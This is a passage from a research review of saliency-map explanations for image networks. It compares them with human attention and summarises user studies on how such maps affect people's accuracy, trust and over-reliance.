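For two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and Xception, human attention maps were less faithful than Grad-CAM maps. Attention maps from the eye movements of people explaining a label were more faithful than those from people naming the object, probably because people can name an object after one glance at a distinctive part. For two object detectors, however, the human attention maps scored better than the saliency maps on insertion in most cases, and they also scored better on deletion for YOLOv5s. Some saliency maps seemed to score better on deletion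 for Faster R-CNN, but Liu and colleagues distrust that result because the network's saliency maps are fragmented, and earlier work suggests that fragmented maps distort deletion scores.

They conclude that people and detectors look for similar features, which existing saliency methods fail to capture, while people and classifiers rely on different ones. Part of the problem is that Grad-CAM's single weight for each feature map lets a map for one car also mark other places with similar features. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested FullGrad-CAM, which multiplies the feature maps by the gradients cell by cell:

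$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k\Big)$$

Its maps resembled human attention more closely, but they were often patchy.

The reversal may therefore reflect poor saliency maps as much as human attention. It also follows from the detectors' task. A detector has to draw a box around each vehicle, so much of its evidence must be on or near the vehicle, which is where people look when they search for one. Covering a car will therefore make the detector lose it. A plain outline of every vehicle might have done as well as the eye movements and would have been a useful baseline.

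Across individual driving scenes, a map's similarity to human attention barely predicted its faithfulness. Similarity's correlation with insertion was 0.18 for YOLOv5s, which is about 3% of the variance, and 0.09 for Faster R-CNN. Its correlations with deletion were close to zero.

Liu and colleagues then adjusted the saliency method to make its maps more like the human ones. Classifiers' maps became more plausible but usually slightly less faithful, a trade-off also seen when steering maps towards predicted ratings. For detectors, both qualities improved, except on the disputed deletion test for Faster R-CNN.

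Most of the improvement for YOLOv5s came from smoothing the saliency maps. The full method raised the correlation with human attention from 0.36 to 0.69 and the insertion score from 0.010 to 0.084. Smoothing alone, with a width learned from the human maps, reached 0.67 and 0.081. The raw maps were probably too patchy, so this gain doesn't show that human attention helped much in identifying which features the detector used.

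### Recognising a photograph from 5% of its area

In their comparison of Grad-CAM and XRAI, Müller and colleagues also had a network classify the image segments that people had seen. They made four sets of segments from 60 photographs of lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields by blacking out all but the most important 5% of each photograph. To select that 5%, they used Grad-CAM for one set, XRAI for another, people's eye movements for the third and areas people had drawn for the fourth. Grad-CAM and XRAI were both applied to a ResNet-152 network.

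In the stricter of two experiments, 24 people saw a label and then a segment, and decided whether the two matched. Wrong labels were always similar to the right one, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. The network's answer counted as correct if the right label was among its top five out of 365.

| Source of the segment | Objects: people's errors | Objects: network correct | Landscapes: people's errors | Landscapes: network correct |
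|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 30% | 15.0% | 15% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 50% | 19.4% | 0% |
| Eye movements | 4.0% | 35% | 12.9% | 5% |
| Drawn areas | 4.2% | 80% | 10.4% | 15% |

Like people, the network did better with XRAI on objects and with Grad-CAM on landscapes, but there were only 20 photographs of each type. It recognised 10 objects with XRAI and 6 with Grad-CAM, and no landscapes with XRAI and 3 with Grad-CAM. It recognised no indoor scenes from 5% of the picture. With larger segments, it recognised indoor scenes best with XRAI, although people had made the most errors on those scenes with XRAI at 5%.

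People and the network disagree more clearly about the human segments. People did about equally well with eye movements and drawn areas, but the network recognised 16 of the 20 objects from drawn areas and only 7 from eye movements. Müller and colleagues point out that the two kinds of segment show much the same content. Those from eye movements consist of scattered blobs, which people can ignore but which may confuse a network. They have not yet tested this explanation, but it fits the general problem that networks react unpredictably to partly hidden images.

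The network also did better with the drawn areas than with the regions from its own saliency maps. Revealing a region tests only whether it is enough for the network to find the label, so this result doesn't show that people know what the network uses. A neatly cut-out lighthouse may well be enough, even if the network relied partly on the coast when it had the whole photograph.

### When localisation, preference and faithfulness coincide

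The results for classifiers and detectors suggest that the answer depends mainly on how much of the model's evidence lies on the object. Suppose a perfectly faithful map would have a fraction $\rho$ of its total score on the object, and the map under test has an energy share of $s$. Then

$$\text{share of the score in the wrong place} \;\ge\; |s-\rho|$$

A map with an energy share of 0.9 can be perfectly faithful if $\rho$ is also 0.9. But if $\rho$ is about 0.19, as the Shapley values in the boat-and-water example imply, at least 71% of the map's score must be in the wrong place. This bound is only a minimum, so a map whose energy share equals $\rho$ may still mark the wrong part of the object.

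All three should coincide when the evidence is on the object, people expect it to be there, and the saliency method tracks the network well. Object detectors come close to meeting the first two conditions. Some classifiers may too. Müller and colleagues cite work by Rong and others on telling similar bird species apart, in which people looked at the feature that distinguishes the species. A network also needed less of the picture when human gaze chose the visible area than when a saliency method did.

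Even then, the agreement is only approximate. If a network recognises a dog by one ear, a faithful map highlights only that ear. Its energy share is perfect because all the highlighting falls on the dog, but its IoU is poor because most of the dog is left out. People who dislike missing regions may prefer a map of the whole dog.

When a network relies on evidence outside the object, such as the sky behind the birds, a map cannot both localise the object well and be faithful to the network. People who expect the network to use the bird will probably prefer a map that marks the bird, but people who know that it uses the sky might well prefer one that marks the sky. Adebayo and colleagues warned some participants about possible cues, but asked them to judge the network rather than choose between maps.

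A saliency map can mark a region without showing what about it mattered, whether that is the blur in a background or, as with the foxes' ears, some property of the right part of an object. The map may still do well on localisation, preference and faithfulness, even though the viewer has learned little about the model.

Researchers can estimate how much a classifier relies on the object before they use localisation metrics. Testing the classifier on empty backgrounds, as Adebayo and colleagues did, shows whether it can predict the class from the background alone. Testing it on birds in front of bamboo and dogs in front of the sky would show which cue it relies on when object and background conflict.

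## What user studies found about usefulness and trust

The user studies described so far are only a selection. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, looked for every study of how saliency maps affect people's performance on image tasks and found 68, in 52 publications. (Müller also led the comparison of Grad-CAM and XRAI.)

### How the review chose its studies

Müller searched Google Scholar and three other databases in February 2024 for studies that used real maps of a real neural network and measured what people did, such as how accurately they answered, how long they took or how often they agreed with the AI. Müller excluded studies in which participants only reported their preference, trust or understanding, because people often like explanations that do not help them. Studies with a simulated AI were also excluded, such as the one in which physicians saw boxes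 from a fictional system.

The review set no minimum standard of quality, and only 53% of the studies reported any statistical analysis of performance. The systematic database search produced 14 of the 52 publications, while 22 came from following citations and most of the others from earlier collections, so another reviewer might well have found a somewhat different set.

Müller divides the tasks into two kinds. In AI-focused tasks, people judge the AI, for instance by predicting its answer or deciding whether it relies on something it should not. In image-focused tasks, they use the AI's help to make a decision about the image, such as naming a bird.

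### Benefits, costs and null effects

In the 47 studies that Müller counts as having a baseline without maps, 55% found a benefit, 30% found a cost and 70% found a null effect. The figures add up to more than 100% because one study can find a benefit in one condition and nothing in another. The appendix lists the outcomes study by study, although it marks such outcomes for 49 studies, not 47. Counting them by task gives this breakdown:

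| Focus of the task | Studies | Benefit | Cost | Null effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 32 | 21 (66%) | 10 (31%) | 21 (66%) |
| The image | 15 | 5 (33%) | 5 (33%) | 11 (73%) |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Benefits were twice as common in AI-focused tasks as in image-focused ones. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06 in Fisher's exact test) because there were so few image-focused studies, and some of the studies are not independent because they come from the same publication. The two kinds of task also require people to know different things, which is a better reason to distinguish them.

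### Why the results vary

A saliency map shows where the evidence is, so it should help when knowing the location is enough. Müller found the most consistent benefits when people had to detect that an AI relied on the wrong part of a picture. Maps did not help people understand why an AI confuses two similar classes. Colin and colleagues gave people the same task with images of foxes, wolves and leaves, so the wording of a task doesn't reliably predict whether maps will help.

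Saliency maps add little to most image-focused tasks, because people can already see the object or don't know what to make of it once they have found it. Learning a new category is an exception. Mac Aodha and others used maps as feedback while teaching people to recognise butterflies, eye diseases and Chinese characters, which improved the learners' later performance when the maps were no longer shown. Chess is a partial exception, as Puri and others found that one kind of map helped experienced players choose moves, but two other kinds made them play worse by marking too many or too few positions.

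In AI-focused tasks, saliency maps mostly helped when the AI was wrong, perhaps because people assume that what is easy for them is also easy for the AI, and a strange map corrects that assumption. In image-focused tasks, maps helped only when the AI was right, because a map for a wrong answer directs people to the wrong evidence.

The choice of saliency method mattered less than Müller expected. It made the clearest difference when people had to recognise a picture from the marked pixels alone, which is not how people use maps in practice. Even maps that marked regions people consider irrelevant did little harm. When Chu and others asked people to guess the age of a face, for example, distorted maps led to about the same accuracy as normal ones. This counts against localisation metrics, which would score the two kinds of map very differently.

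However, where a map places its highlights probably matters when the task is to find something. In a visual quality control experiment by Müller and two colleagues, people did worse with misplaced highlights than with none. The explanations were simulated, so the experiment did not qualify for the review. The target detection studies that might have qualified compared people who had both an AI and a map with people who had neither, so nobody could tell whether the AI or the map had helped.

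There is also some evidence that ratings can track usefulness. Ray and others had people guess which image an AI would pick in a question-answering game. In one experiment, highly rated maps improved the guesses. In another, good maps made no difference and bad ones made the guesses worse. But a rating may partly reflect how well the task was going, so these results do not show that people can tell in advance which maps will help them.

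There is little evidence on how the usefulness of saliency maps varies with the image or the user. Maps seem to work best when a class depends on a single, distinct object. Only three studies looked at differences in users' expertise, which is too few to say who benefits most.

The result can depend on what the maps are compared with. Kim and others, who ran both studies in the last row of the table, found that people who saw maps did better than random guessing, but those people had to choose among predictions labelled "class 1", "class 2" and so on, with only the maps to tell them apart. A control map that ignores the classifier is a harder test. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) explains that the experiments on wolves, leaves and foxes included one because any picture next to the examples might make people pay more attention. The hardest comparison is with the AI working alone, and people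 with maps seldom did better than that.

Saliency maps also did worse in 19 of the 25 studies that compared them with extended maps or other kinds of explanation. But Müller points out that researchers often design such studies to show the advantages of their own method.

### Misreading the maps

The most common bias reported in the review is taking a sensible-looking map as a sign that the AI is right. In several studies, maps made people agree with the AI more often without making them more accurate, and Kim and others found that maps led people to believe wrong predictions. This is over-reliance, or accepting an AI's answers more readily than its accuracy justifies.

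Maps can also lead people to agree more with an AI when agreement is less warranted. Cau and others asked people to identify handwritten digits with an AI's help. Compared with people who had no explanation, those shown maps agreed more with predictions the AI was unsure of and less with confident ones, the opposite of what they would have done by following the AI's confidence.

People also misjudge which features a network uses. Balayn and others found that people tend to regard the marked features as relevant when the prediction is correct and as irrelevant when it is wrong, although a network may use the same feature in both cases. In an experiment by Kim, Wattenberg and others, networks could classify a picture by its content or by a caption printed on it, and people shown saliency maps could not always tell which one a network had used.

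Professional developers told interviewers that saliency maps help them form and test ideas about what a network uses, but some stopped looking for further faults once a few maps had confirmed their first suspicion. Working with maps also takes effort, and in some experiments it slowed people down.

### Predicting whether a network will find a cat

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) report one of the clearest benefits in the review. They gave 64 people with a technical background a forward simulation task about a VGG-16 network adapted to report any of 20 kinds of object in a photograph. The network scores each kind and reports those that pass a threshold.

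Participants saw 14 photographs, seven for the label "cat" and seven for "horse", and predicted whether the network would report that animal. Each photograph came with 12 similar examples from the training images. The network had detected the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and reported it in three where it was absent. Half of the participants saw a saliency map made with layer-wise relevance propagation beside each example. Independently of this, half saw the network's scores. No one saw a map for the photograph they were making a prediction about. Each correct prediction earned a 50 pence bonus.

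People with maps were right 60.7% of the time and people without them 55.1% (p = 0.045). The gain was less than one extra correct answer in 14, with a margin of error from almost no gain to about 11 points. The scores had no significant effect, and neither maps nor scores changed how confident people felt. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, so a participant who always answered "yes" would have been right 71% of the time, more often than either group.

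Most participants expected the network to be right. Participants across all groups correctly predicted 79.4% of its correct detections, but 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. In their conclusion, Alqaraawi and colleagues give 49.2% and 43.8% for the two kinds of mistake, perhaps because those figures cover only the people with maps. If so, nearly all of the gain from maps came from photographs the network got wrong, which fits the pattern in Müller's review.

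These percentages depend on which photographs the researchers chose. In pilot tests, people could hardly predict the network's output when its score was close to the threshold and could easily predict it when the score was high, so the researchers used photographs with scores in between.

### Why noticing features was not enough

Participants also listed two or three features they thought the network was sensitive to. Alqaraawi and colleagues sorted the answers into features a map can mark, such as ears, legs, fur or a saddle, and general attributes, such as colour, contrast or the background. Features a map can mark made up 83.9% of the answers from participants who saw maps and 54.6% from those who didn't. This effect was much larger than the effect on predictions. For horses, participants who saw maps more often mentioned the legs, tail, belly and outline.

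Alqaraawi and colleagues offer several reasons why people who noticed more features hardly predicted better. A map describes one photograph, and the same feature can look very different in another because its size or angle has changed. A map also doesn't show how much the score would fall without the feature, or whether two features count for more together than separately. Someone who has learned that legs matter still can't tell whether a photograph of a horse standing in long grass will score above the threshold.

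People learn least from the saliency maps of misses, which are also the mistakes they find hardest to predict. The map of a missed cat marks very little because the network detected little evidence for a cat, and the map cannot show the evidence that would have been needed.

Finally, a network may respond to brightness or contrast, which are properties of the whole picture, so a map cannot mark their location. Maps may even draw attention away from such causes, since people who saw maps mentioned colour and background less often. The study did not test which features the network used, so it is unclear whether they were wrong to do so. The answers show what the maps led people to believe about the network, and the small gain in accuracy suggests that some of these beliefs were true or at least useful.

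### Examples instead of maps

People may prefer an explanation that has no saliency map. In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) showed online workers an input, the network's prediction and two explanations, and asked which explanation was better. They collected 4,970 choices from 455 people, on photographs, text, sound and heart recordings. For photographs, they used CIFAR-10 and compared one method that shows similar training images with five that mark parts of the picture.

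| Explanation of a photograph | Chosen when available |
|---|---|
| Similar training images | 89.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8% |
| LIME | 47.7% |
| Plain gradient | 39.4% |
| Anchor (a rule-based relative of LIME) | 38.9% |
| SHAP | 33.7% |

These are preferences in the strict sense, and participants preferred examples to saliency maps by a far larger margin than they preferred any saliency method to another. Grad-CAM++'s overall win rate of 50.8% understates how well it did against the other maps, because a fifth of its comparisons were with the examples. If it lost to the examples as often as the other maps did, it won about 61% of its comparisons with those maps.

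People also preferred training examples as explanations for sound and heart recordings. For text, they preferred LIME's highlighted words, and the most similar training texts often seemed unrelated to the input. People apparently chose examples when the resemblance was obvious.

Jeyakumar and colleagues suggest that people preferred training images to saliency maps partly because the maps showed what the network used. If a map marks the sky as the reason for the label "airplane", people may reject it because they would have pointed to the airplane. Training images avoid this problem, since three more pictures of airplanes look like a good reason for the label whether the network relied on the wings or the sky. The researchers warn that their results show which explanations appeal to people without technical knowledge, not which explanations are better.

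People's performance only partly matches this preference. Nguyen and colleagues found that similar images helped people more than maps on ImageNet but misled them on dog breeds. In Müller's review, maps usually did worse than examples or prototypes. The exceptions include cases where the AI was confident but wrong, which is when people most need a warning.

### Studies since the review

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, which appeared a few months after Müller's search, fills one of the gaps. Besides the experiment with radiologists, it includes one with factory workers, whose task was to approve pictures of faultless products and reject pictures of defective ones. One group saw an AI's score, and the other saw the same score with a heatmap. Both groups had the AI, so any difference must come from the heatmap. The group with the heatmap performed better,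 which supports the idea that maps help people who are looking for something.

The position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) is more pessimistic about trust. It cites an experiment in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without judging its content. If people treat saliency maps the same way, improving a map's localisation or faithfulness would do little to prevent over-reliance. The paper recommends making users check the AI actively, for example by asking them why its recommendation might be wrong. However, the evidence it cites is about explanations in general. The results on saliency maps are more mixed, since people did react to the content of maps that missed the dog or marked the snow.

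Other researchers have added information about *what* the network detected to a map of *where*, an approach Müller considers promising. *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to name the pattern that each part of a network responds to and to write an explanation in plain words. In one example, a part of the network that responds to rows of wooden sticks was active on the French fries beside a cheeseburger. The language model wrote that the network had recognised the fries, which often come with cheeseburgers. The network may have responded to any row of parallel sticks, so the text could make it seem more sensible than it is. Kůr and colleagues had 21 volunteers rate such texts for quality and helpfulness, but these ratings cannot show whether readers understood the network correctly.

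### How much a count of results can show

Müller warns against relying too heavily on the percentages, because a benefit in one condition counts as much as a large benefit in every condition. Small studies also often find no significant effect even when maps help. If the true gain in the experiment with cats and horses was the observed 5.6 points, a replication of the same size would find a significant effect only about half the time.

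As with the dog breeds, the mix of right and wrong answers in a test can also turn one effect into another. Consider a task in which people accept or reject the AI's answers, and a map that makes them accept right and wrong answers more often by the same amount $\Delta$. If the AI is right with probability $p$, people's accuracy changes by

$$p\,\Delta - (1-p)\,\Delta = (2p-1)\,\Delta$$

With $\Delta$ = 10 percentage points, the map raises accuracy by 6 points if the AI is right 80% of the time, has no effect at 50%, and lowers accuracy by about 3 points if the AI is right a third of the time. The same map, which never helps anyone tell right answers from wrong ones, would therefore appear helpful, ineffective or harmful depending on how often the AI is right.

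Some of the classifications are debatable as well. The 2022 experiment by Adebayo et al. is classified as showing a benefit, even though its saliency maps helped neither the warned nor the unwarned participants. Colin et al. and Fel et al. both tested maps on an AI that often confuses two classes. Müller describes their results in the same words, but one is classified as a null effect and the other as a negative effect. Both teams also used the same test design, so their six entries are less independent than they appear.

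The count is still good evidence against the claim that saliency maps generally help people, because so many studies with different designs failed to find a benefit. It is much weaker evidence about which maps help. Only 14 of the 68 studies compared people's performance with automatic metrics, and half used a single saliency method, so that half cannot show whether a metric ranks methods correctly. Müller concludes that similarity to the regions people select does not predict usefulness, but cites only two publications for this. One is by Nguyen and colleagues, whose correlations came from photographs that the network had classified correctly.
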